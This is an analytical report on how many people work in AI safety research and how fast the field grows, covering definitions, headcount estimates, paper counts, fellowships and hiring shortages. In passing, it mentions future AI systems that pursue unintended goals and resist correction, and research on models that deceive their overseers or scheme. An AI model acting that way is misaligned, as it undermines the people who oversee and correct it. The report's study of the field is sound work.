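# How the number of AI safety researchers grows, and why people enter the field

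## What is an AI safety researcher, and how does a field grow?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. The harm might come from someone who uses a chatbot to plan an attack, or from a future system that pursues goals its makers never intended and resists correction. Few people do this work for a living. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that around 300 people were doing technical work on existential risk from AI in 2022. Existential risks threaten humanity's survival or its control over its own future. The number of people has risen since, and people in the field disagree about what makes it rise.

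### What the researchers do

Technical researchers study and modify AI systems, while non-technical researchers work on policy, governance, forecasting and advocacy. 80,000 Hours divides technical research into empirical and theoretical work. Empirical researchers experiment on existing models. They might train a small model to be deceptive so they can test detection methods on it, or trace the internal computations that lead a model to a particular answer, which is called interpretability. They spend much of their working day programming. Theoretical researchers work more like mathematicians, looking for properties that a safe system should have and proving theorems about them. There are fewer theoretical jobs than empirical ones.

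Job advertisements give examples of the work. FAR.AI, a nonprofit institute with about 30 staff, wants a *Research Scientist* to work out research directions, run experiments and write up the results. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has advertised for a *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Model Transparency*, to join a team that works on evaluating and overseeing frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. On the non-technical side, a *Technical Governance Researcher*, at a salary of $120,000 to $200,000, analyses AI policies and standards and writes reports for policymakers. That role also includes designing evaluations and threat models (accounts of how an AI system could come to do harm), so technical and non-technical work overlap.

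Civil servants who work on AI policy are less clearly researchers. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* lists the US federal cybersecurity agency and an office of the Department of Energy among possible employers, and 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says that political and relationship-building skills matter as much as subject knowledge in federal jobs. Whether an official who negotiates testing rules is a "researcher" depends partly on how the word is used, and some headcounts use it for anyone whose job is AI safety.

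AI safety researchers work at AI companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and at universities, nonprofits and governments. Universities may employ more of them than an outsider would guess. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 people who described themselves as working on AI safety or ethics, and 70.9% of them worked in academia. Most were recruited through a single conference, though, so that share may not hold for the whole field.

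### Where the field ends

AI safety research has no official definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, notes that the subject has no journal of record and no category of its own in the main research repositories. People define the field differently, and *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes three conceptions of it. The Safety Conception includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether that harm is bias, invasion of privacy or terrorism. The Catastrophic Conception includes only, or mainly, work on large-scale harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception defines the field by its method, as research that applies the techniques of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

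Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the Safety Conception because they think it best explains what the accepted research topics have in common, and because they expect that people who adopted it would judge each project by the harm it could prevent. Their argument is about what "AI safety" ought to mean, and it does little to settle who should be counted. A total that includes every fairness researcher doesn't help someone who wants to know how many people study the loss of human control over AI.

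ETO needed a definition for its own statistics and chose a broad one: research on making AI systems do what they are for, with few harmful side effects, under real conditions. This takes in robustness (coping with noisy, unfamiliar or hostile inputs), explainability and bias, but leaves out most research on public policy. The same piece of work can fall inside one boundary and outside another:

| Work | Any harm from AI | Catastrophic harm only | Safety engineering | ETO's definition |
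|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model deceives its overseers | in | in | in | in |
| Making an image classifier cope with noisy pictures | in | out | in | in |
| Measuring racial bias in a lending algorithm | in | out | depends on the method | in |
| Proposing a licensing scheme for very large models | in | in | out | usually out |

Published counts of AI safety papers differ enormously, although definitions explain less of the difference than one might think. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research. A 2026 LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a narrower definition. The post used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, with one separate class for ethics and fairness and another for truthfulness, reliability and explainability.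 Only 215 papers from 2019 to 2023 were classified as safety.

That is a two-hundredfold gap, mostly because ETO searched far more literature. If its 45,000 articles are 2% of the total, ETO searched more than two million, about a hundred times the 22,661 papers that the three conferences accepted in those five years. The remaining factor of roughly two comes from the share of papers each team counted, 2% against a little under 1%. That difference is only a rough measure of the definition's effect, since leading conferences may publish a different mix of topics from the rest of the literature.

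The definition also affects which employers seem to matter. In the company ranking on ETO's *AI safety* page, which covers 2019 to 2024, IBM has 241 articles and the German engineering firm Robert Bosch has 93. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten. Under the narrower definition in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, OpenAI staff appear on 74 papers and Anthropic staff on 51.

A broad count adds a lot of ordinary reliability work. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and grouped them by the risk each one addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which included work on whether a system would let people correct it. They take this as a reason to stop treating existential risk as the core of the field. But their sample was already tilted away from existential risk,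 because it consists mainly of peer-reviewed papers up to November 2023 and leaves out the online forums where people worried about catastrophe do much of their writing.

AI ethics is a different case, because including it would bring in a second community. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, trace the two to separate origins. AI safety formed around the fear that AI systems could slip out of human control, whereas research on fairness gained momentum from evidence of bias in systems already in use, such as those that inform decisions about whom to detain before trial. The two communities still work mostly apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyzed 6,442 conference papers and found that over 80% of collaborations take place within safety or within ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026),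 in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to rate some 3,500 papers, about half from each side, on how far they dealt with the other side's concerns. They found that 95.4% fell into the class they call disengagement. Including ethics in a headcount would therefore mostly add people who had not already been counted.

### A short history

Around 2000 the field was a handful of people, several of them at a nonprofit founded that year and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made much of the early argument that a machine far more intelligent than humans could kill them. Bo and colleagues date the formal beginnings of both AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s, when organisations were putting AI systems to practical use. Universities and companies had safety teams from about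 2016, and a paper that year by Dario Amodei and colleagues set out much of the early technical agenda. Growth sped up from about 2020, but in 2021 Dean and colleagues still called AI safety a nascent community with no conference of its own, only regular workshops at larger ones. Interest in governing AI grew in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 26 safety papers accepted at three conferences in 2020 and 999 in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come.

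### Stock and flow

The number of people in a field at a given moment is a stock. The people who enter and leave over a year are flows, and they determine next year's stock:

N(next year) = N(now) × (1 − share who leave) + entrants

If a field starts the year with 1,000 people, loses 10% of them and gains 300 entrants, it ends the year with 1,200, which is growth of 20%. This is the entry rate of 30% minus the exit rate of 10%, both measured as shares of the starting number.

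If the same number of people enter each year, the field's percentage growth slows. Suppose 300 people enter every year and 10% of the field keeps leaving. The 1,200 become 1,380, a 15% rise, and then 1,542, a rise of about 12%. Growth stops at 3,000, when as many people leave each year as enter. To keep growing by 20%, the field would need 360 entrants in the second year and 432 in the third. Recruitment must therefore grow exponentially for the field to do so, unless fewer people leave.

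The same headcount can result from different numbers of people entering and leaving. The field would also have reached 1,200 if 5% had left and 250 had entered. Some people who leave stop working on AI, while others move to capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more. Entrants include new graduates and people who have worked on robustness for years but only now describe it as safety. The total can also rise without anyone changing jobs if the person counting adopts a broader definition of a safety researcher.

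Researchers can be counted as individuals or as full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so five professors who each spend one day a week on the subject make one FTE, but a list of names would include all five. The identity holds in either unit as long as every term uses the same one.

### What can hold growth back

An entrant is someone who wants the work, is able to do it, and finds an employer or funder willing to pay. A shortage of interest, ability or posts can each limit the number of entrants, and the remedy depends on which is scarce. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 2,000 people want to enter it this year. Of those, 500 have the skills, but employers have only 300 posts to fill, 100 left vacant by leavers and 200 new. Then 300 people enter. Persuading another 1,000 people to apply would not change that number, while a grant for 50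 more posts would add 50 researchers. If there were 800 posts, the limit would be the 500 capable applicants. Training would then help, and so would persuasion, since some of the new applicants would already have the skills.

The limits affect one another. 80,000 Hours asks for a quantitative background. It also passes on a rule of thumb from Google DeepMind that the company's safety team would probably interview a research engineer who can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. It attributes the difficulty of getting a job to a shortage of managers. If that is right, money alone may not create many posts in the short run, because the people who could supervise newcomers must first gain experience in the field. 80,000 Hours also tries to raise interest by telling readers that this work may be the most valuable thing they could do with their careers and by offering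 them free one-to-one advice.

Some people expect the field to grow without anyone setting out to recruit researchers. They think that as AI systems become more capable, more people will notice the risks and want to work on them, and employers will pay them to do so. Others think growth depends on field-building, the deliberate effort to enlarge a field through courses, grants, conferences, career advice and fellowships (paid, mentored research placements of a few months).

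## How many are there, and how fast has the number grown?

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so every total is an estimate. The estimates that other people build on come from Stephen McAleese, who put the field at about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 (300 technical, 100 non-technical) and about 1,100 in 2025 (600 technical, 500 non-technical). Nobody seems to have published a full recount for 2026.

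The field probably grew more slowly than McAleese's counts, which nearly tripled in three years. His second list of organisations is much longer than his first, and some of the people he added in 2025 were already doing the same jobs in 2022.

### Counting by organisation

McAleese lists every organisation he can find that works on AI safety, estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each one has, and adds them up. In 2025 he used Google's Gemini to search for organisations and then visited their websites. He based each estimate, which he describes as an intuitive guess, on the organisation's team page, its publications and LinkedIn.

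His technical list for 2025 gives Britain's AI Security Institute 50 FTEs, Anthropic 40, METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do) 31 and Google DeepMind 30. Of the 70 entries, 55 have ten people or fewer, and a few are a single researcher. The total is 645, or 620 without the organisations that have closed. Another version of the list comes to 604, and he rounds to 600. The non-technical list has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs, and the largest is the European AI Office with 50.

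The 2022 count used the same method but covered only about 20 technical organisations. It also had a row called "other", made up of about 80 independent researchers, academics elsewhere and people on training programmes. He first based that row on authors who posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. Readers pointed out that many of those authors already appeared under their employers, so he looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months and counted again.

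In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours estimated that there were 400 FTEs, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. He combined three estimates. The first used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, the second adapted McAleese's table, and the third adapted a calculation by Gavin Leech that counts a share of academic computer science as work on the problem. Their averages for technical staff were 196, 267 and 580 respectively.

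Hilton's total matches McAleese's but only weakly confirms it, because a third of Hilton's total comes from McAleese's data. Hilton's previous figure was 300, and he attributed the increase to a better estimate rather than any notable change in the number of researchers. He also estimated that about 800 people were in complementary roles, but his interval of 2 to 2,357 is too wide for that figure to be useful.

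### Who is missing and who shouldn't be there

McAleese counts people at AI safety organisations, but plenty of people work on AI safety elsewhere. An academic at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, raised this objection to the 2025 count and expected the omissions to outweigh any overcounting. McAleese agreed that his count leaves out, for example, someone who thinks of themselves as a language-model researcher and divides their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods (ways to make a model pursue the goals its makers intend). The academic replied that it also leaves out people who study safety more or less full time but don't use the label. McAleese said he might add an "other" category to catch some of them. His 2022 count had one, so the 2025 count is narrower in this respect.

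The same critic said their own group had 18 technical FTEs, while McAleese's figure was 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and a third was surprised that the list had so few technical researchers for both DeepMind and Anthropic. McAleese explained that he had based his estimates on the companies' published research agendas and output, and had counted only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability. He accepted that his estimates might be too low, because the companies had grown quickly and many of their staff work on safety some of the time.

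The lists also miss Chinese groups. The academic pointed out that the technical list had left out a Beijing institute with "AI safety" in its web address. McAleese replied that he might well be missing a few organisations and asked to hear of any others. The lists contain some Chinese entries, including a group at Peking University with 10 FTEs and Concordia AI with 8, but together these come to only about 45 FTEs out of more than 1,100. That probably understates China's real share, because a search that starts from English-language websites and a community's own directories will mainly find organisations that the community already knows.

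Overcounting mostly affects the non-technical estimates. McAleese estimated 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that covers ethics and the humanities as well as safety. A staff member thought that perhaps a quarter of those were relevant to governing very advanced AI. McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each broad organisation to include, and could lower this one. A reader made the same complaint about the 2022 count, going through the non-technical table and arguing that the total should be about 55 people, not the 93 McAleese then had. In response, McAleese re-estimated several rows, removed two organisations that turned out to have no full-time researchers, and added others that readers suggested.

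The omissions are probably larger for the field as a whole. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* calls the figure of 1,100 a likely undercount, for the same reason as the academic, and estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from advanced AI, but it doesn't show a calculation. This estimate counts people, while McAleese counts FTEs, and the article's list of risks includes small groups using AI to seize power, which many safety organisations don't study.

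A reader compared McAleese's 2022 and 2025 datasets year by year and found that his figures for past years had gone up every time he revised them. His estimate for 2016, for example, had risen from fewer than 50 technical researchers to more than 100. The reader reasoned that if each revision finds people who had been there for years, the latest count is probably also too low by 50 to 100%, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs in 2025. McAleese replied that the longer list explained only part of the revision. He had also changed how he estimated each organisation's size in earlier years, which has a large effect on the growth rate.

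### How the method shapes the growth rate

McAleese has no staff numbers for earlier years, so he estimates them from each organisation's founding date and approximate current size. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from almost nothing to its 2022 size. This gave growth of 28% a year in technical researchers since 2000. In 2025 he assumed, more simply, that each organisation had been its 2025 size every year since its founding. A curve fitted to those figures rises by 21% a year.

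The drop from 28% to 21% doesn't show that growth slowed, because the estimated rate depends heavily on how many researchers a single organisation is assumed to have had in its first year. Under the 2025 rule, Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. Two older institutes add 10 each, so the model starts with 50 technical FTEs in 2010 and reaches 620 in 2025, which is growth of about 18% a year between the end points. If DeepMind had only one safety researcher in 2010 and nothing else changed, the starting figure would fall to 21 and growth would rise to about 25% a year.

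A reader who was around the field in 2015 said that at most 30 people were then doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI. The 2025 model estimates 56 technical FTEs for 2015, and McAleese agreed that this was too high because of the constant-size rule. If 30 is right, the number grew by about 35% a year from 2015 to 2025. But the figure of 30 is one person's memory, and he may have defined the field more strictly than the list does, which now includes 70 organisations.

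McAleese made each of the two published counts at the time, so neither relies on reconstructing the past. The total rose from 300 to 620 in three years, or about 27% a year. Some of that increase may come from a more complete list, because nearly 40 of the technical organisations on the 2025 list already existed in 2022, when he counted about 20. At their 2025 sizes, and including three that have since closed, the older organisations have about 400 FTEs. Organisations founded from 2023 onwards have about 240.

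So a 2022 count using the 2025 list could have found up to 400 instead of 300. At 400, growth since then would be about 16% a year. That is too low, because it assumes that no older organisation grew in three years, and Anthropic and DeepMind plainly did. The 27% is probably too high, although the lack of an "other" row in the 2025 count makes growth look slower. Including more organisations can explain at most 100 of the 320 extra technical FTEs, a little under a third. It probably explains less, because some of the 80 people in the 2022 "other" row worked at organisations that now have their own rows.

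| Technical staff | Start | End | Growth a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted to 2010–2025 | – | – | 21% | Early years too high |
| 2015–2025, one reader's recollection | 30 at most | 620 | 35% | Rests on one memory |
| 2022–2025, both counts as published | 300 | 620 | 27% | Later list is longer |
| 2022–2025, same list in both years | about 400 | 620 | 16% | Older organisations cannot grow |

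The constant-size rule also makes the most recent years hard to interpret. When one reader thought that the curve had begun to flatten in 2025, McAleese answered that it was only September and that he hadn't yet found all of the year's new organisations. Even with a complete list, the field grows in this model only when someone founds an organisation, and new organisations are usually small. Those founded in 2023 have 136 FTEs in the list, including 50 at the AI Security Institute, while those founded in 2025 have 24. The curve would have flattened even if established employers had hired 200 people in 2025. The model removes people only when their organisation closes, as it does with 25 FTEs in 2024, so other departures don't appear in it.

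McAleese's count of non-technical staff rose from 100 in 2022 to about 500 in 2025, which would mean growth of 71% a year, but much of that increase isn't real. Organisations founded since 2022, many of them government bodies, account for about 195 of the 489 FTEs. The other 294 are at organisations that already existed when McAleese counted 100. Some of these did grow, but he counted 5 people at the Leverhulme Centre in 2022 and 25 in 2025, and if a member of its staff is right that a quarter of the 25 are relevant, the true figure hardly changed. McAleese also points to Google Scholar, where the number of researchers who list "AI governance" among their interests rose from 45 to more than 300. Researchers choose those labels themselves, so the increase includes both new arrivals and people who relabelled their existing work. The number of non-technical staff has certainly grown since 2022,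 and probably faster than the number of technical staff, but these figures aren't good enough to calculate a growth rate.

### Counting papers instead

Counting publications provides a check that doesn't depend on a list of organisations. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) examined 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three cover ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Silva counted the safety papers in order to argue that safety research neglects harm to Black people.

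A language model first used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. Its instructions were to choose safety or ethics when the class was unclear. A second model then rated how central safety or ethics was to each paper in those two classes, and Silva dropped the papers where it was a side note. Of the 3,172 papers first classed as safety, 2,182 remained.

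A paper counted as safety work if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. They accepted 160 in 2023 and 580 in 2024, so most of the increase came in the last two years. On average, the number of safety papers more than doubled each year, while the total number of accepted papers grew by about 24% a year.

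To check the labels, Silva ran a sample through a different language model, which agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them at the first stage. The two models agreed on 85% about whether safety was central enough to count, but most papers pass this stage, so even careless labels would often match by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement was only moderate. One of the paper's authors then reviewed 34 of the disagreements about centrality and sided with the original model in 29. Errors of this kind could change the total in any year by a fair amount, but they couldn't produce a 38-fold increase if the real number were flat, and the uncorrected first-stage figures rise in the same way.

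The total depends much more on how safety is defined. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found 2,874 papers that used safety keywords but no ethics ones, under a definition that includes robustness. When Silva compared the two datasets, only 27% of the papers that *Mind the Gap!* counts as safety fell into the narrower safety class. Nearly a third were classed as reliability, and another third as general machine learning. For instance, a paper on "safe" reinforcement learning may only be about making a robot explore cautiously.

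The definition may also exaggerate the growth. Under Silva's rules, a paper on making an image classifier resist hostile inputs counts as reliability, but a paper on making a chatbot resist them counts as safety. Someone who had spent ten years on hostile inputs and moved from image classifiers to chatbots in 2023 would start to count as a safety researcher without changing their interests. More than half of the safety papers in 2020 were about understanding models, mainly interpretability. By 2025 most were about attacking or constraining models, work that chatbots made popular. Very few papers deal directly with the dangers that people in the field talk about most. Only 28 papers in six years covered control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

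Even so, the rise doesn't seem to be an artifact of one classifier, since the LessWrong count of three conferences described earlier used its own prompts and shows a similar rise. In *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched publication databases for work up to 2019 and found a marked increase from 2015, which suggests that growth began before 2020. But they included ethics, fairness and privacy, and most of the growth came from explainability, so their result is weak evidence about the study of catastrophic risk.

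The number of papers has therefore grown several times as fast as headcounts. Researchers at the listed organisations may publish more than they used to, or send to conferences what they once posted online. But given how many papers there are, many of their authors were probably never on McAleese's list. *Mind the Gap!* found 20,690 different authors, or about 3.2 for each paper it covered. If the same ratio held for Silva's 1,282 papers in 2025, about 4,000 people wrote or co-wrote a safety paper at these conferences that year, compared with 620 technical FTEs on the list. This estimate is rough, and most of the 4,000 probably did other work too. If they spent an average of one day a week on safety, they would amount to about 800 FTEs.

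This fits a guess McAleese made in a comment on a forum thread, *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*. He guessed that the number of people working on safety in academia had grown faster than the number at new organisations, so the true total could be much higher than his model's estimate. If he is right, 27% a year is the growth rate of the organised part of the field, and the number of people who do at least some safety research has grown faster.

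### Safety staff and capabilities staff

People often show how small the field is by comparing the number of safety researchers with the number of people who make AI more capable. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote in 2022 that there were about 100 safety researchers and more than 100,000 capabilities researchers. McAleese thought the capabilities figure was far too high, because he would count only people who advance the state of the art.

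*Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is a newer and more careful source for the larger group, although it measures something else. It estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development in March 2026, which it defines as designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling and deploying AI systems. Earlier estimates were higher because they also included people who only use AI tools at work and people whose jobs AI may change. CSET trained a classifier to identify job advertisements for development roles, found 331,445 of them in 2025, and then used a dataset of employee profiles to estimate how many people hold such jobs.

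Comparing the 519,000 AI developers with McAleese's 1,100 gives about one person in AI safety for every 470 developers, or one technical safety researcher for every 840. These ratios are poor measures. The safety figure covers the world and the developer figure only the United States, so worldwide there must be more developers per safety researcher. But most of the 519,000 don't work on frontier models. An engineer who adapts an existing model to sort a retailer's customer complaints is an AI developer by this definition, but contributes nothing to the capabilities that worry safety researchers. Some safety researchers are presumably among the 519,000 as well, since they also train and fine-tune models. With 80,000 Hours' "few thousand" in place of McAleese's 1,100, the first ratio would be nearer one to 170.

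It is even harder to tell whether safety has gained on capabilities. One reader of the 2025 count thought it had fallen behind. He noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine-learning papers doubled roughly every two years. He guessed that the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's 21% for technical safety staff. But the constant-size rule lowers the 21% figure, and OpenAI's 3,000 employees include salespeople and lawyers. If safety is growing by 27 to 35% a year, the two ranges overlap. Safety gained a great deal when measured by its share of papers at Silva's ten conferences, which rose thirteenfold in five years.

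## What stands between wanting the work and getting it?

Most newcomers to technical AI safety take a course or join a student group, then apply for a fellowship, and then look for a job. The fellowships reject nearly everyone who applies, yet employers complain that they can't find people to hire, even at salaries near half a million dollars a year. Most of the applicants are early in their careers, and employers mainly want people who already know how to run a research project.

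### Courses and student groups

Getting started in AI safety is easy. BlueDot, a training organisation, runs courses on AI governance and strategy, and university groups introduce many students to the field. Kairos, which supports those groups, had only three employees until spring 2026. Engineers who want to move into safety can apply to ARENA, a London bootcamp of four to five weeks. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists its entry requirements as Python and some basic mathematics. ARENA covers travel, accommodation and meals, and anyone who doesn't get a place can work through its materials online.

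Choosing a direction can be hard. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI*, a forum post by someone new to the field, describes a confusing number of organisations and kinds of work. It also warns that the two main routes, technical research and governance, are becoming more competitive. Would-be researchers on either route usually do a fellowship next.

### What the fellowships offer

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is the largest and best-known technical programme. Its fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London on a research project with a mentor from a major AI company, and some stay for another six to 12 months. AI companies also run their own fellowships. Business Today gives the terms of Anthropic's fellowship, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes OpenAI's. Pivotal, in London, takes technical and governance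 researchers, and *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* sets out its terms.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Selection and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, with an optional extension | $1,250 a week, with housing in Berkeley | 80% of pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | four months | $3,850 a week in the US | about 1.6% of applicants get in; 25–50% of earlier fellows had job offers |
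| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | nearly five months | monthly stipend | current fellows finish in February 2027 |
| Pivotal | nine weeks | £6,000–8,000 in total, plus £2,000 for accommodation | about 70% of recent fellows went on to funded extensions |

The results in the last column measure different things. A job offer is a firmer outcome than a funded extension, which lasts up to six months and may not lead to a job. Anthropic's programme also has tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine-learning systems, so a fellow who gets an offer won't necessarily work on safety. More than 80% of its earlier fellows produced a paper or other public work, which future employers can read.

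On the governance side, GovAI runs summer fellowships in London and Washington. Its 2027 London programme includes a track for people in communications, operations and programme management, who have few other ways into the field. According to a spring 2026 review of the field's hiring needs, there are roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, and perhaps several hundred people finish them each year. At least a few of these fellowships left places unfilled despite plenty of applications.

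### How hard it is to get in

The same review found that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. A LessWrong guide from May 2026, which Larkin cites, gives acceptance rates of 3 to 10% for selective full-time programmes and about 20% for part-time remote ones. It reports that the Anthropic programme accepted 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications, or a little over 30 people.

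These rates make an applicant's chances look worse than they are, because one person can apply to many programmes. One student describes applying to several in a single winter (yeedrag, 2025, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*). Someone who applies to five programmes that each accept 3% would have about a 14% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. They aren't, since several programmes will want the same strong candidates. Some of the competition may also have little to do with AI safety. The head of LinkedIn says that job seekers in general send 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*).

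Even so, the standard is high for people at this stage. The student already had a first-author conference paper and a summer internship in red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Selection also depends partly on luck. Some programmes receive thousands of applications per round and can spend very little time on each, and even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well. Many technical programmes and some governance programmes leave places empty, which suggests that selectors would rather turn away a good candidate than admit a weak one.

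### After the fellowship

Some fellows go straight into a job. Others take an extension, start a doctorate, live on a grant or apply for another fellowship. An analysis of 647 current and former fellows from nine of the more advanced programmes found that 11.1% did another fellowship afterwards, and 12.4% had done one before. Among the GovAI fellows in the sample, the figures were 10.2% and 12.7%. At ERA, a ten-week programme in Cambridge, 20.2% of fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with 6.9% at MATS.

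People who want to pursue their own research agenda now have a few salaried options. MATS runs a residency of six to 24 months that takes up to 30 people a year and pays annual salaries of $155,000 to $285,000. One of its tracks is for people who want to found an organisation. Anthropic has a shorter residency for established technical leaders. Incubators also help founders, but they usually want evidence of credibility, which people tend to get through research. Someone who would make a good director but a mediocre researcher can therefore fail to get a fellowship in the first place.

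### Where would 1,800 new people go?

The spring review projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If 80% of 2,250 fellows, the midpoint of that range, did the same, 1,800 people would enter the field in one year. McAleese's 2025 count came to only about 1,100 FTEs, with growth of about 230 a year since 2022. Either most of these fellows won't stay, or the field is much larger than that count.

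Some fellows appear in the total more than once, but this explains little. In the sample of 647 people, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. If each had done exactly one other, and in the same year, 2,250 completed fellowships would represent about 1,850 people. At 80% retention, that still leaves 1,480 entrants. The overlap within a year must be smaller, because many people do their two fellowships in different years.

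Retention is a more promising explanation. The 80% figure from MATS describes a prestigious programme at a time when fewer people were finishing fellowships. The analysis of 647 profiles also gave about 80%, but its compiler used AI tools to extract the data, judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and calls the result directional. His sample covers only advanced programmes and includes people who were still on a fellowship, both of which probably raise the figure. Most of the 2026 fellows attend other programmes, some of them short or remote.

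Retention also depends on how many posts there are. If employers have 400 posts for new researchers in a year, 80% of fellows can stay when 500 finish, but only 18% can when 2,250 finish, however good their training was. MATS could still keep its own rate near 80% by placing its fellows ahead of other programmes' fellows, but the overall rate would still be 18%. The 2022 and 2025 headcounts suggest that established organisations were creating a few hundred posts a year, so a shortage of posts probably lowers retention.

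Fellows on extensions, doctoral students and independent researchers with grants work on AI safety without taking a post, so a count based on organisations' staff pages will miss many of them. Fellows also contribute research during their fellowships, even if they all leave afterwards. If 2,250 people each spend 12 weeks on a full-time project, together they do about 520 FTEs of research, nearly half of McAleese's total.

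The numbers would also be easier to reconcile if the field had been undercounted. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an attempt that spring to count the staff of every AI safety organisation for MATS, which plans to publish the results. The contractor who did the counting notes that he was not included in any organisation's headcount himself. He also found people listed at several organisations, often because they had funded those organisations, so adding up staff lists can also overcount. Like McAleese, he had to guess how much of a broad organisation to include. One programme for young researchers, for example, puts an estimated 10 to 25% of its money and effort into AI risk.

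The table tries several combinations. The larger field of 3,000 is an illustration based on 80,000 Hours' "few thousand". Growth is before anyone leaves.

| People who finish | Share who stay | Entrants | Growth if the field has 1,100 | Growth if the field has 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,250 | 80% | 1,800 | 164% | 60% |
| 1,850 | 80% | 1,480 | 135% | 49% |
| 1,850 | 50% | 925 | 84% | 31% |
| 1,850 | 25% | 460 | 42% | 15% |

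Correcting only the retention rate or only the size of the field is not enough to bring growth in line with past years. With a field of 1,100, even 25% retention would produce faster growth than almost any estimate for those years. With a field of 3,000 and 50% retention, growth would be 31%, close to the 27% a year between McAleese's two counts of technical staff. It seems most likely that many more fellows leave than the 80% figure implies and that the field is two or three times the size of the published count. Growth may also really have jumped in 2026. Nobody will know until someone follows up with that year's fellows, some of whom will take a year or more to find a job.

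### Why employers still can't find people

METR is the clearest case of an organisation with money and unfilled jobs. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in 2026 that it lacked talent, not funding. It had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has since secured commitments of about $71 million.

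METR's top advertised salary rose by 23% in two years. In 2024 it offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. An advertisement from early 2026, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, offered $250,000 to $450,000, and more for exceptional candidates. In the last year of that period, METR grew from McAleese's estimate of 31 FTEs to about 35 people. The advertisements may not be for identical jobs, but higher pay hasn't quickly brought in large numbers of suitable recruits.

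The fullest account of what METR's staff said is 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Business Insider article. Barnes said METR would ideally be many times its current size. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limits how many questions the team can study, especially about how AI models reason internally. He said he would be delighted if the field had ten times as many people.

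When employers complain of a shortage, they mean that too few applicants meet their standard. They could in principle lower it, but many don't because less qualified recruits would need more supervision. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that the scarcity of experienced researchers makes organisations extremely selective. They look for recruits who can work independently, because nobody has time to train them.

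Suppose an organisation has five senior researchers who can each supervise two juniors, so it can employ ten juniors. If a donor doubles its budget, it still can't employ more unless it finds another senior researcher or a junior who needs no supervision. A bad hire would also take up supervision that could have gone to a better one.

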